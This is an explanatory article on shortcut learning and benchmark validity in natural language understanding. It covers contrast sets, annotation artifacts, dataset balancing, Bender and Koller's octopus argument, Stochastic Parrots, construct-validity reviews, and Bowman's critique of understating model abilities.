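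Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets by editing the original test items by hand. No model took part in the editing, so the new items don't reflect one model's weaknesses. One person could produce around 1,000 items in about a week. Models scored as much as 25% lower on the contrast sets than on the original tests. Srikanth and Rudinger later did something similar with the premises of SNLI.

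Gardner and colleagues also propose a stricter measure, consistency, which gives credit only if a model answers every item in a contrast set correctly. Consistency is lower than accuracy partly because one wrong answer fails the whole set. A model with an independent 90% chance of getting each of four variants right will get all four right only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). A low consistency score therefore doesn't show by itself that a model uses a shortcut. They point out that a high score doesn't prove understanding either, because nobody can write every possible variant.

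### Changing how workers produce the items

If the cues come from the writing task, a different task might produce fewer of them. *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection* (Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues, 2020) tested this by having professional annotators produce 8,500 training items with the MultiNLI method and another 8,500 with each of four alternatives. The researchers measured the cues with a RoBERTa model given only the hypotheses. To measure how useful the data was, they trained RoBERTa on each set before fine-tuning it on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight other language tasks.

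| How annotators produced the hypotheses | Hypothesis only | SuperGLUE average |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote them from scratch, as in MultiNLI | 57.9% | 72.2 |
| Wrote them for a whole paragraph | 48.3% | 70.3 |
| Edited a copy of the premise | 40.4% | 69.6 |
| Edited a different but similar sentence | 45.1% | 70.3 |
| Wrote sentences true, or false, of only one of two premises | 56.9% (two labels) | 69.2 |

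Without any NLI training, RoBERTa averaged 67.3 on SuperGLUE. All four new methods therefore produced useful data, though less useful than the standard method's. They also reduced the cues. Editing the premise reduced them most, perhaps because annotators then started from the same words whatever the label. Bowman and colleagues suggest that these methods might still be good for making tests, but they didn't build any checked test sets, so their experiment doesn't settle this.

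Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020), in *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, went further and stopped asking workers to write sentences. A program paired similar sentences from news or Wikipedia, or paired an English sentence with a machine translation of a matching foreign one, and workers only chose the labels. For the same money, this gave about twice as many items as the standard method. But RoBERTa did worse on other tasks after training on them. Training on the paired news sentences lowered its average on five tasks by 3.9 points, while training on news items written in the standard way raised it by 0.3.

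The automatic pairs had fewer words that predicted a label, but they strengthened the cue that HANS had exposed, which was word overlap between premise and hypothesis. In the standard news items, the premise and hypothesis shared 24% of their distinct words on average when the label was entailment and 18% when it was not. In the automatic pairs, the figures were 47% and 22–23%. A hypothesis-only baseline can't detect overlap, so the automatic pairs could appear to have fewer cues than they did.

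### Competency problems

All these remedies depend on some idea of which patterns are illegitimate. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, offer a strict definition. They call a task a competency problem if no single feature, such as the presence of one word, gives any information about the label. For a feature *x* and any label *y* out of *k* labels, this means

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}$$

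The word "amazing" occurs more often in positive film reviews than in negative ones, and a company sorting reviews should use that fact. But a competent reader knows that "amazing" can appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence, and works out the meaning from how the words combine. Gardner and colleagues therefore argue that in a test of language understanding, the word alone should not help predict whether a review is positive.

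People who write items will rarely meet this standard. Suppose a writer thinks of equally many items containing some word for each of two labels, but discards a fraction *r* of those with the second label. The word will then go with the first label in 1/(2 − *r*) of the remaining cases, or about 56% if *r* is 0.2. Collecting more data in the same way leaves this imbalance in place and makes it easier to detect and learn. Adding writers helps if their habits differ, but not if they all follow the same instructions.

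To find such words, Gardner and colleagues use a standard statistical test. If *n* is how often the word occurs, *p̂* is the share of those occurrences with a given label and *p*₀ is the share expected without bias, then

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

Suppose a word occurs in 1,000 SNLI hypotheses and 400 of them are contradictions. With three labels, the expected share is one third, so

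$$z = \frac{0.400 - 0.333}{\sqrt{0.333 \times 0.667 / 1000}} \approx \frac{0.0667}{0.0149} \approx 4.5$$

For a word chosen in advance, a result this large would almost never occur by chance. But SNLI has about 28,000 different words, and testing all of them makes such a chance result more likely. Gardner and colleagues correct for this by requiring a *z* of roughly 5, which this word would just miss. It would pass with 408 contradictions, or with the same 40% share in 10,000 hypotheses, which would give a *z* of about 14.

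The test therefore finds common words with slight biases, which rank low by PMI. In SNLI, the words most clearly tied to the neutral label were "for" and "to". Gardner and colleagues then gave a fine-tuned model inputs of a single word each. The probability it assigned to contradiction was on average 12.5 percentage points higher for the 50 words most clearly tied to that label than for the 50 least tied to it. Because single-word inputs are so unnatural, the model may treat the same words differently in real sentences.

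The theory also implies that editing items removes the bias if the edits change the label about half the time, under strong assumptions that Gardner and colleagues admit are unrealistic for language. In the contrast set for BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, edits typically changed the label 43% of the time, and almost all the word biases disappeared. In the film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the biases stayed about as strong, probably because editors replaced words of praise with words of criticism, or the other way round, so the same words still went with the same labels.

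### How much to balance

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, object that balancing single words is too weak. They give a miniature training set for judging sentiment:

| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word occurs once with each label, so the set meets the definition of a competency problem. A model can still label every example correctly by memorizing the word pairs, but it will then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Preventing this would require balancing word pairs too. But if "very good" were positive only half the time, no model could learn its meaning from the data. If every combination of words were balanced, up to the length of the longest text, the data would contain nothing to learn.

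Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that even partial balancing can remove knowledge that models need. People leave most of what they mean unstated, so readers rely on defaults, such as that an elephant is taller than a zebra or that someone who receives a gift is happy. These defaults sometimes fail, but a reader without them would understand very little. Schwartz and Stanovsky would rather give models more context, let them decline to answer when the context is insufficient, and rely less on fine-tuning with large datasets.

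This second argument applies mainly to training data, because a test does not erase what a model has already learned. A test in which elephants are taller than zebras only half the time would measure whether the model can set aside a default assumption when the text contradicts it, which is also part of reading.

Jacob Eisenstein's reply, *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022), concerns what makes a correlation spurious. Gardner and colleagues base their definition on information, meaning whether a word helps predict the label. Eisenstein compares this with counterfactual invariance, the requirement that a model's prediction should not change when someone changes an irrelevant part of the input. He had helped define that requirement a year earlier in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021). *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language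 Alike?* (2022) explains that Eisenstein used a toy example to show that neither condition implies the other.

In the miniature training set, "not" gives no information about the label, but removing it from "not good" reverses the meaning, so a model should not be invariant to it. Conversely, if one director's films happen to get good reviews in a collection of film reviews, the director's name predicts the label, even though replacing it with another name would leave the reviewer's opinion unchanged. Balancing word counts would treat "not" and the name alike, but a model should use "not" and ignore the name.

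### Bowman and Dahl's criteria

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, agreed that the standard benchmarks were broken but thought adversarial tests were the wrong fix. They proposed four criteria for a good benchmark. The first is validity, meaning that a higher score should be strong evidence that a system is better at the task. This requires covering the full range of relevant language and keeping artifacts rare enough that no system can get near human scores by using them.

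The second criterion is reliable labels. Some questions that annotators disagree on have no right answer, such as whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". A model can learn from the training data how most annotators decide such cases, and so score higher than a person who gives only their own opinion. Bowman and Dahl cite Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), who found that about 20% of items in several NLI datasets were significantly ambiguous.

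A benchmark also needs enough items to detect the differences that matter. A few thousand are usually enough to distinguish 80% accuracy from 81%, but distinguishing 98% from 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. They estimate that 500,000 NLI items with ten labels each would cost over a million dollars. Finally, a benchmark should not reward harmful social biases. Since no single test can cover all such biases, they suggest reporting separate bias scores alongside the main one.

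They argue against adversarial tests on the grounds that collecting items which current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. Selecting for failure removes items that test skills the target model already has, so the test can't show whether a new model lacks those skills. It also favours models that make different errors from the target, even if they make just as many. A researcher could exploit this by pre-training a model on different text so that it makes different errors.

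After training on the first two rounds of ANLI, BERT scored 33.4% on round 3, while RoBERTa, the target of that round, scored 20.4%. RoBERTa was almost five points better on MultiNLI. BERT's score on round 3 was no better than guessing, so a program that picked labels at random would also have ranked above RoBERTa. Nie and colleagues noticed that the target models did worse than other models, and suggested using a more varied group of targets.

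Bowman and Dahl would keep ordinary test sets and improve how people make them, for instance by having experts add items that fill gaps in what crowd workers wrote. They cite OCNLI, a Chinese NLI dataset from 2020 whose makers paid writers a bonus for avoiding overused words and constructions. They still see a use for adversarial work in occasional contests, where people would try to fool several systems to compare how hard each is to fool.

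## How three critical papers of 2020 and 2021 used the findings

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, co-wrote three widely read papers that used the shortcut studies in broader criticisms of AI. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) argued that a model cannot learn meaning from text alone. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) argued that ever larger language models waste research effort and produce fluent text that misleads people, among other harms. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) argued that no finite dataset can represent general ability.

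They cite few of the shortcut studies, and for different claims:

| Study | Bender and Koller | Bender and colleagues | Raji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gururangan and colleagues on annotation artifacts | – | – | Results on GLUE are subjective |
| McCoy and colleagues on HANS | BERT's success on MultiNLI rests on word overlap | – | – |
| Niven and Kao on argument reasoning | BERT's apparent reasoning comes from artifacts | Leaderboards mislead; no understanding takes place | An example of a useful kind of test |
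| Le Bras and colleagues on filtering datasets | – | The same two claims | – |
| Heinzerling's Clever Hans essay | New tasks need careful design | – | Removing parts of the input can expose cues |

Only Niven and Kao appear in all three papers. Their evidence was also the narrowest, since it came from a single task.

### Whether text alone can teach meaning

Bender and Koller's argument grew out of a long Twitter discussion in 2018, which *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the debate, traces to a blog post. Bender and Koller define form as any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language:

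$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Bender and Koller (2020) define meaning as a relation *M* between *E*, the set of expressions, and *I*, the set of communicative intents, which are the purposes for which people use language. *M* contains each pair (*e*, *i*) in which the expression *e* can convey the intent *i*. Someone who hears "Open the window!" understands it by working out what the speaker wants done to an actual window. Bender and Koller use "language model" to mean any system trained only to predict text. Such a system sees many expressions but never an intent, so they conclude that it cannot learn *M*, however much text it gets.

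The main thought experiment in "Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) has two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and sending each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A describes a catapult she has built for coconuts, it can still pass as B by replying "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say such things. Then a bear chases A, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus cannot help her because it does not know what bears or sticks are.

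A second example is a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub but never shown what any program does when it runs. Bender and Koller's point is that asking this model to run a program would be unfair, because its training data lacks the information the task requires.

The octopus resembles the man in John Searle's 1980 thought experiment, the Chinese Room, who answers questions in Chinese by following rules from books without understanding a word. Searle assumed that the man's answers would be as good as a Chinese speaker's, but Bender and Koller predict that a system trained only on form would fail a sensitive enough test. Experiments can therefore provide evidence about part of their argument.

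In 2020, Bender and Koller tried a few prompts on GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019. For a prompt about a bear attack, one of the completions was "Take one stick and punch the bear, and then run faster to the store." They also had the model complete "Three plus five equals" five times. It gave seven, six, ten and five, and once no number. Bender and Koller thought this sum was beyond any pure language model. Also in 2020, Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3, which was also trained only to predict text, added two-digit numbers without error after seeing worked examples.

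A defender could answer that arithmetic must then require only form. Bender and Koller say something similar about translation. By 2018, researchers could train translation systems on separate texts in two languages, without any translated sentences. Bender and Koller admit that if these systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they would infer instead that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. If a text-only model's success at a task always shows that the task doesn't require meaning, no result on any task can count against their conclusion.

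Critics also reply that text carries more information about the world than the octopus story suggests. People write that coconuts fall, float and crack because coconuts do these things. A model could learn to predict such sentences by representing how the things they describe are related. Translation without paired sentences shows that the pattern of relations in one language can be matched to that in another, and the same might work between words and images.

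Bender and Koller answer that people keep having new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many replies. This overlooks that the octopus might learn general rules, which would let it answer messages it has never seen. Even then, it could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects. Whether that means it does not understand "coconut" depends largely on how one defines meaning. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, recommends that undergraduates who study Bender and Koller's paper also work through the natural counterarguments.

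The argument applies less directly to the large language models of 2026, because developers no longer train them only to predict text. Training also uses images, people's ratings of answers, and the results of running code the model has written. Bender and Koller allow that a model could learn some meaning from data that connects language to something else. They agree that a learner able to interpret unit tests, which are short programs that check whether code gives the right output, would have partial access to what the code means.

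### Where Bender and Koller need the experiments

The argument from principle does not use the shortcut findings. The paper cites HANS and the study by Niven and Kao earlier, as reasons to doubt that BERT's scores reflected reasoning. The octopus thought experiment would be unchanged if BERT had passed both tests, and BERT's perfect score on HANS after extra training does not refute the argument.

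The experiments matter more later in the paper, where Bender and Koller consider fine-tuned models. An NLI label gives a model information about how two sentences are related in meaning, which is more than form. Bender and Koller therefore say that their argument does not apply to models trained on such data, and that a sophisticated enough network might learn some aspects of meaning from it. BERT's benchmark scores came from models fine-tuned in this way. To argue that these models had learned quirks of the data rather than meaning, Bender and Koller have to rely on the two experiments.

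"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) overstates a finding by McCoy et al. (2019) when it says that BERT's performance on MultiNLI depends on overlap heuristics. The strict form of these heuristics applies to too few MultiNLI items to account for most of BERT's score.

Bender and Koller also suggest that if a system beats the rate at which annotators agree with one another, the task probably has statistical artifacts. Bowman and Dahl later pointed out that a model can also beat that rate by learning how most annotators label disputed items.

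### Misdirected research and fluent text

Much of the criticism in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* is unrelated to benchmarks. Bender and colleagues object to the energy that training uses, to datasets too large for anyone to document, and to the overrepresentation of some groups in web text. For example, GPT-2's training text came from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's users in the United States were men.

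The paper's argument about research effort depends heavily on the shortcut studies. About 26% of the papers that Bender and colleagues sampled from three leading language conferences since 2018 cited BERT. Many researchers were measuring how well such models did on tests of understanding, which took time from other work, such as methods for languages with little text. Bender and colleagues ask whether anyone has learned how to build a system that understands language if a large model can "cheat its way through tests meant to require language understanding." If the rising scores had instead reflected better understanding, the effort would have served the field's stated goal.

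Bender and colleagues then make the strongest claim in the three papers. They write that "no actual language understanding is taking place" when language models do these tasks, and that removing spurious cues from the test data can show this. They cite work by Niven and Kao and by Le Bras and colleagues.

Neither study shows that much. Niven and Kao's result concerns BERT fine-tuned on one small dataset. When Le Bras and colleagues filtered the easy items out of SNLI, RoBERTa's accuracy fell sharply, but people's accuracy fell too. RoBERTa also scored 14 points higher on the filtered items with the premise than without it. The experiment can't show whether it gained those points through further shortcuts, such as word overlap, or by understanding part of what the sentences meant.

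Bender and colleagues add that Bender and Koller's theoretical argument leads to the same conclusion. But the high scores they discuss came mainly from fine-tuned models, and the theoretical argument explicitly excludes such models.

The paper's title comes from a separate argument about how readers interpret text. People guess what the author believes and intends, even when there is no such author. Bender and colleagues call a language model a "stochastic parrot" because it joins pieces of language according to how likely they are to occur together, without reference to meaning. A reader who mistakes the output for a person's considered words may trust it too much.

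Bender and colleagues give the example of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested in 2017 over a Facebook post. He had written "good morning" in Arabic, and the site's automatic translation turned it into "attack them" in Hebrew. Fluent mistranslations are dangerous because readers can't tell from the text that anything is wrong. This is true whether the system understands nothing or understands most sentences and gets a few wrong, so the argument doesn't depend on the shortcut studies. They also object that nobody is accountable for such text, which would still be true if the model understood every word.

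*Changing the World by Changing the Data* (Rogers, 2021) collects early replies to the paper, mostly about training data. Yoav Goldberg argued that some uses require a model of how people actually write, including the language we would rather they didn't use. Goldberg and Jacob Buckman both suggested keeping offensive text in the training data, so that a model can learn to recognize it and developers can filter it from the output. Michael Lissack dismissed the paper as advocacy. Rogers accepts Goldberg's point about studying language as it is and considers filtering the output a complement to choosing data carefully. She answers Lissack that research papers often advocate an agenda.

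The argument about wasted effort has held up less well since 2021, because the research that Bender and colleagues wanted to redirect led to the large language models of 2026, which are useful for far more than benchmarks. Other research might have achieved more for the same money, especially for languages with little text.

### What a high score is worth

The claims in these papers range from "a high score is weak evidence of understanding" to "there is no understanding". Bayes' rule makes the difference clear. Let *U* mean that a model understands the language in a test, and *H* that it gets a high score. Then

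$$\frac{P(U \mid H)}{P(\text{not } U \mid H)} = \frac{P(U)}{P(\text{not } U)} \times \frac{P(H \mid U)}{P(H \mid \text{not } U)}$$

The last fraction compares how likely a high score is with and without understanding. Suppose a researcher gives a new model a 10% chance of understanding, so the odds are 1 to 9. She thinks a model that understands has a 90% chance of a high score and one that doesn't has only a 5% chance. The fraction is 18, so a high score raises the odds to 2 to 1, a probability of about 67%.

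She then learns that the test is full of cues, and decides that a model without understanding has an 80% chance of a high score. The fraction falls to 1.125, the odds become 1 to 8, and the probability is 11%. Finding the cues has removed nearly all the support that the score gave, but the probability is still slightly above the 10% she started with.

To lower her probability that a model understands, a reader needs a result that is more likely if it does not. A challenge set can provide one. BERT's answers on HANS are good evidence that it had not learned from MultiNLI to use grammar for inference. They are weaker evidence about models with other training, and BERT itself did much better after training on a few hundred added examples. Understanding also comes in degrees, which a formula with only *U* and "not *U*" cannot represent. Samuel Bowman soon objected that critics were using such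 failures to understate what newer models could do.

### Why a benchmark cannot contain everything

Raji and colleagues took their title from a 1974 *Sesame Street* book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. Its rooms follow no system. One is for carrots, and another is for things so noisy that you can't hear yourself think. The last door is labeled "Everything Else" and leads outside.

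Raji and colleagues compare this museum to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and to GLUE and its successor SuperGLUE. GLUE's makers asked colleagues for suggestions, received 30, and dropped many for practical reasons such as licences and awkward formats. The final benchmark had two tasks on single sentences, two on similarity and paraphrase, and four on inference. None tests pragmatics, the way context affects what a speaker means. In ImageNet, 45% of the images came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India.

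People still drew broad conclusions from benchmark scores. When Microsoft's DeBERTa model passed the human score on SuperGLUE in January 2021, the company called it "an important milestone toward general AI". Raji and colleagues regard this as a failure of construct validity, because the benchmark's data covers far less than the claim does.

Shortcut studies test whether a score on MultiNLI measures inference between sentences at all. Raji and colleagues object to the further step of treating such tasks as a measure of language understanding in general. Removing every cue from GLUE would not answer this objection. A model would then have to do the eight tasks properly to earn its score, but they would still be eight tasks in English.

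They therefore make little use of the shortcut findings. They cite Niven and Kao as an example of adversarial testing, which they recommend for finding where a system fails. They cite Gururangan and colleagues once, to support the claim that a benchmark reflects the viewpoint of the people who made it. That is an odd use of the study, since the word "sleeping" in a false caption reflects a worker's haste more than a point of view.

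An earlier version of the paper, which Raji and colleagues presented at a workshop in 2020, relied more on findings about shortcuts. It cited experiments on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, in which models still answered questions correctly after researchers had shuffled the words into nonsense. Raji and colleagues took this as a sign that the models did not truly understand the text, and they also mentioned critiques of NLI. In 2021 they dropped this passage and added a section on construct validity.

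One reply to the general argument is that every exam is finite. A driving test covers only a few streets, and we accept it because people who pass usually drive safely on others. How well a benchmark score predicts performance outside the test has to be measured. Showing that the tasks were chosen for convenience gives a reason to doubt the prediction, but it doesn't show that the prediction fails. Raji and colleagues accept that GLUE can be used to test whether a model generalizes across its own tasks.

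In 2020, Bender and Koller recommended testing models on many tasks, because a system that captures meaning should do well on all of them, and called SuperGLUE a good step. But a year later, Raji, Bender and their co-authors used SuperGLUE as an example of flawed benchmarking. The two views are compatible if SuperGLUE is one useful test among many and its users claim no more than that.

### Audits, documentation and stereotypes

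Much of this criticism came from research on fairness. In the 2018 study *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial face-analysis systems on photographs balanced by gender and skin type. The systems made the most errors on women with darker skin, which their overall accuracy had concealed. Raji later worked with Buolamwini on a follow-up audit. McCoy and colleagues used a similar method when they split BERT's HANS results by label.

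Other work concerned dataset documentation. Gebru and colleagues proposed "datasheets" that record how and why a dataset was made, and Bender and Batya Friedman proposed "data statements" that describe whose language it contains. Such records help, but may not be enough to reveal cues. Bowman and colleagues described their instructions to SNLI's writers in 2015, including the example with the dogs, but researchers did not publish the hypothesis-only results until 2018.

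A 2017 study of SNLI, *Social Bias in Elicited Natural Language Inferences*, connects the two kinds of problem, although none of the three papers cites it. Rudinger, May and Van Durme used the same PMI measure that Gururangan and colleagues would use a year later, but they used it to compare words for people in the premises, such as "woman", with the words that workers then wrote in the hypotheses. They found that the hypotheses often followed stereotypes about gender, race and age. The task encourages this, because a worker who reads that a woman is standing in a street, and has to write something that might also be true, must guess something about her. This study would have supported Raji and colleagues' point about viewpoint better than the one they cited.

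The same method of writing therefore produced words that give away the label and words that express a prejudice. Rogers treats both as reasons to choose data more carefully, and one of her examples involves both problems. In a dataset for detecting abuse, the word "football" may occur mostly in abusive tweets. A model trained on this dataset can use the word as a shortcut, and will then also classify innocent football fans as abusive.

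Psychologists developed the concept of construct validity in the 1950s for tests of things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Raji and colleagues cite Jacobs and Wallach, who applied the concept to fairness in computing, and Bowman and Dahl, who wrote that they knew of no simple test for whether a benchmark is valid.

### Construct validity in 2025 and 2026

This part of the criticism has become a research field of its own. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for large language models. They filtered 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 by keyword and with a language model, then had 29 experts read the remaining papers.

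| What the reviewers looked for | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of the ability being tested | 78.2% |
| Evidence or argument that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |
| Comparison with other benchmarks for a similar ability | 35.2% |
| Comparison with people | 32.4% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models | 16.0% |
| Only items that were easy to obtain | 12.3% |

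Of the definitions, 47.8% concerned something that has no agreed meaning, such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

These figures describe what benchmark developers reported, and a test can be valid even if nobody has argued for its validity. The percentages are also approximate. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper.

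Bean and colleagues take their definition of a benchmark from Raji and colleagues and cite Bowman and Dahl on why validity matters. From the introduction through the results, they cite none of Gururangan and colleagues, McCoy and colleagues, or Niven and Kao, but their advice reflects the same concern. They tell designers to check whether a model's errors follow from something other than the ability being tested. They also warn against relying on questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its question writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so, much as with an annotation artifact, a good score may not carry over to problems with larger numbers.

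In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested the validity of 56 benchmarks by running 53 models on them. Seventeen of the benchmarks were for capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 were for safety. For each pair of benchmarks, they calculated how similarly the two ranked the models. If benchmarks measure what their makers say, two reasoning tests should agree closely, and a reasoning test should agree less with a knowledge test. Psychologists have used this approach since 1959.

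The capability benchmarks often failed the second part, because their rankings agreed about as closely across different abilities as within one. Safety benchmarks often failed the first part, because tests of supposedly the same thing agreed only weakly. Desai and colleagues think this may be because benchmark makers mean different things by terms such as "bias". One test, BBQ, seemed to measure the wrong thing. Its questions are meant to reveal social bias, but accuracy on them ranked models more like the reasoning tests did than like the other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model.

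The result for capabilities also has a less troubling explanation. The open models in the study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and large models tend to do better at everything. Children aged five to fifteen would also rank similarly in reading and arithmetic, although these are different skills. The result even gives some support to using finite benchmarks, since a model's rank on one test was a fair guide to its rank on others. But ranks only compare models with one another, and do not show that even the best model has the ability named in a benchmark's title.

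Like Bean and colleagues, Desai and colleagues cite Raji and colleagues in their introduction but none of the early shortcut studies. Comparing model rankings can't replace the kind of check those studies used. If two reasoning tests contained the same cue and the better models exploited it more, the rankings would agree closely, and both tests would look valid. Similarly, Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same kind of task or scoring sometimes agreed more closely than benchmarks for the same ability. To find a shared cue, researchers still have to remove part of the question or change it so that the cue points to the wrong answer.

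## Bowman's case against understating what models can do

Samuel Bowman helped build SNLI and co-wrote the 2018 study that described its annotation artifacts, but by 2021 he thought many researchers had overcorrected. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) begins with three well-known failures: BERT's scores on HANS, Niven and Kao's experiment with arguments, and an older experiment on reading comprehension. Bowman does not dispute the results, but he objects that other researchers cited such results as facts about language models in general, including newer models that nobody had tested in the same way. He calls this underclaiming, which means implying that the best current systems are much less capable than they are.

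### Distractor sentences in SQuAD

The reading comprehension experiment used SQuAD, a set of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Each answer is a stretch of words from the paragraph. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, suspected that systems could not tell a sentence that answers the question from one that merely shares words with it. They tested sixteen systems by ending each paragraph with an added sentence that shared words with the question but did not answer it.

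Jia and Liang gave a system a paragraph stating that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. When asked which quarterback was 38 in that game, the system correctly answered John Elway. They then added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the paragraph, and the system changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

A program drafted these sentences. It replaced names and numbers in the question with similar ones and some other words with their opposites, so that "ABC" became "NBC" and "domestic" became "foreign". It then picked a false answer of the right type and combined it with the altered question to form a statement. Crowd workers corrected the grammar, and other workers removed sentences that conflicted with the right answer. This left up to five sentences per question, and the main test used whichever one lowered the system's score most.

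SQuAD gives partial credit through a measure called F1. If *P* is the share of the system's words that belong to the correct answer, and *R* is the share of the correct answer's words that the system gave, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

A system that answers "quarterback John Elway" instead of "John Elway" has a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1, so its F1 score is 0.8.

The systems' average F1 fell from 75% to 36%. People's score also fell, from 93% to 80%, but mostly because they had up to five chances to make an ordinary mistake on each question. When Jia and Liang picked one distractor at random, people lost only about 3 points, while the systems still averaged only about 47%. In the four systems that Jia and Liang studied most closely, 97% of the new errors were answers taken from the added sentence, compared with 27% for people.

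Jia and Liang also retrained one system on paragraphs with distractors, and its score on the main test rose from 35% to 70%. But it scored only 39% when they moved the distractors to the start of the paragraph and used different false answers, apparently because it had learned to ignore the last sentence.

None of the sixteen systems had pre-training like BERT's. Bowman collected the scores of two later models that did, BERT and XLNet:

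| | Year | Original questions | Random distractor | Worst distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet, the best of the sixteen on the original questions | 2017 | 81% | 50% | 39% |
| BERT-base | 2018 | 87% | 72% | 64% |
| XLNet-base | 2019 | 89% | 77% | 69% |
| People | 2017 | 93% | 89% | 80% |

In two years, the error on the worst distractor fell from 61% to 31%. Bowman concludes that there was no reason to expect the systems of 2021 to fail in a similar way or to a similar degree. But by his own figures the weakness had shrunk, not disappeared, because XLNet still lost 12 points to a random distractor, more than three times what people lost. He knew of no results on this data for models newer than 2019.

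### How true results became false claims

In 2020 Tal Linzen, one of the researchers behind HANS, cited Jia and Liang to support his claim that when "current deep learning systems" are given data unlike their training data, "their behavior is unpredictable and inconsistent with that of humans". Bowman objects that the cited evidence came from systems older than BERT, and that readers would think the failure was a permanent feature of neural networks. Linzen could have cited better evidence from his own work with McCoy, which had shown that BERT's accuracy on parts of HANS varied widely between training runs. His claim may therefore have been right about many models of 2020, even though this citation did not support it.

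Part of the problem is that analyses lag behind model releases. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers that analysed pre-trained models at a leading language conference in 2021. None of them studied a model newer than summer 2019, and five studied only BERT. The median gap between a model's release and the analysis was nearly three years. Anyone reviewing the literature would therefore compare the newest models' successes with the failures of much older ones, and might conclude that the successes were not real.

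Bowman thinks researchers could often have run the same analysis on a newer model with little extra work. He gives the Winograd pronoun problems in SuperGLUE as an example of what they might have missed. BERT did slightly worse than guessing on these problems, while Microsoft's DeBERTa scored 96%. The example only partly supports him, because others doubted that high scores on such problems reflected common sense. A reader in 2021 could accept that DeBERTa was much better at the test and still wonder what it had learned.

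Researchers have also cited a theoretical argument as evidence of how models behave. Bowman accepts Bender and Koller's argument that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning, if "meaning" refers to a relation between language and the world outside it. By that definition, a translation system could have a rich internal model of the world, use it to interpret every sentence, and still have no access to meaning. The argument is therefore not evidence of how well the system translates. Yet Utama and colleagues cited it in 2020 for the finding that fine-tuned models exploit biased patterns in the data. Jang and Lukasiewicz cited it in 2021 to motivate a new training technique, although their model would still learn from text alone.

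Tests like ANLI, which consist of items that a chosen model got wrong, cause a different misunderstanding. BERT scored 0% on the first round because of how the test was made. Bowman points out that a careful human annotator would also score 0% on a test made only of ambiguous items on which the other annotators outvoted them. He concludes that absolute scores on such tests are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities".

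Even so, Talmor and colleagues cited ANLI in 2020 as showing that language models ignore negation. Bowman makes a related complaint about *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which used scores on filtered data to argue that no understanding takes place. The filter removed items that weaker models found easy. This did not force scores to zero, but it could lower them by an arbitrary amount.

Bowman's objection does not apply to every test designed to expose a weakness. McCoy and colleagues generated HANS from templates and kept the items that models got right. Jia and Liang chose whichever of several distractors hurt each system most, but they also counted the questions the system still answered correctly. A low score on either test was informative about the models tested.

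### Why understatement might do harm

False claims lead researchers to waste time on problems they no longer have, but Bowman was more worried about how such claims influence people outside the field. Companies were already using language models to moderate content and screen job applicants. These models had biases about race and gender that nobody could reliably remove, and he saw no reason to think that larger models would solve the problem.

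Bowman thinks that a researcher who urges a company to withdraw such a system by stressing that it doesn't understand language will be unpersuasive, and that the argument will backfire, if the company can see that the system does what the company wants. A hiring manager who finds that a program saves time and picks good candidates will discount the researcher's general claim, and may then ignore the accurate warning that the program treats some applicants unfairly. This is plausible, but Bowman gives no example of it happening.

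Bowman's other reason is that governments and researchers cannot prepare for the effects of future models if they misjudge how far the technology has already come. He expected progress over years or decades to disrupt medicine, law and education and to make surveillance and misinformation campaigns more effective.

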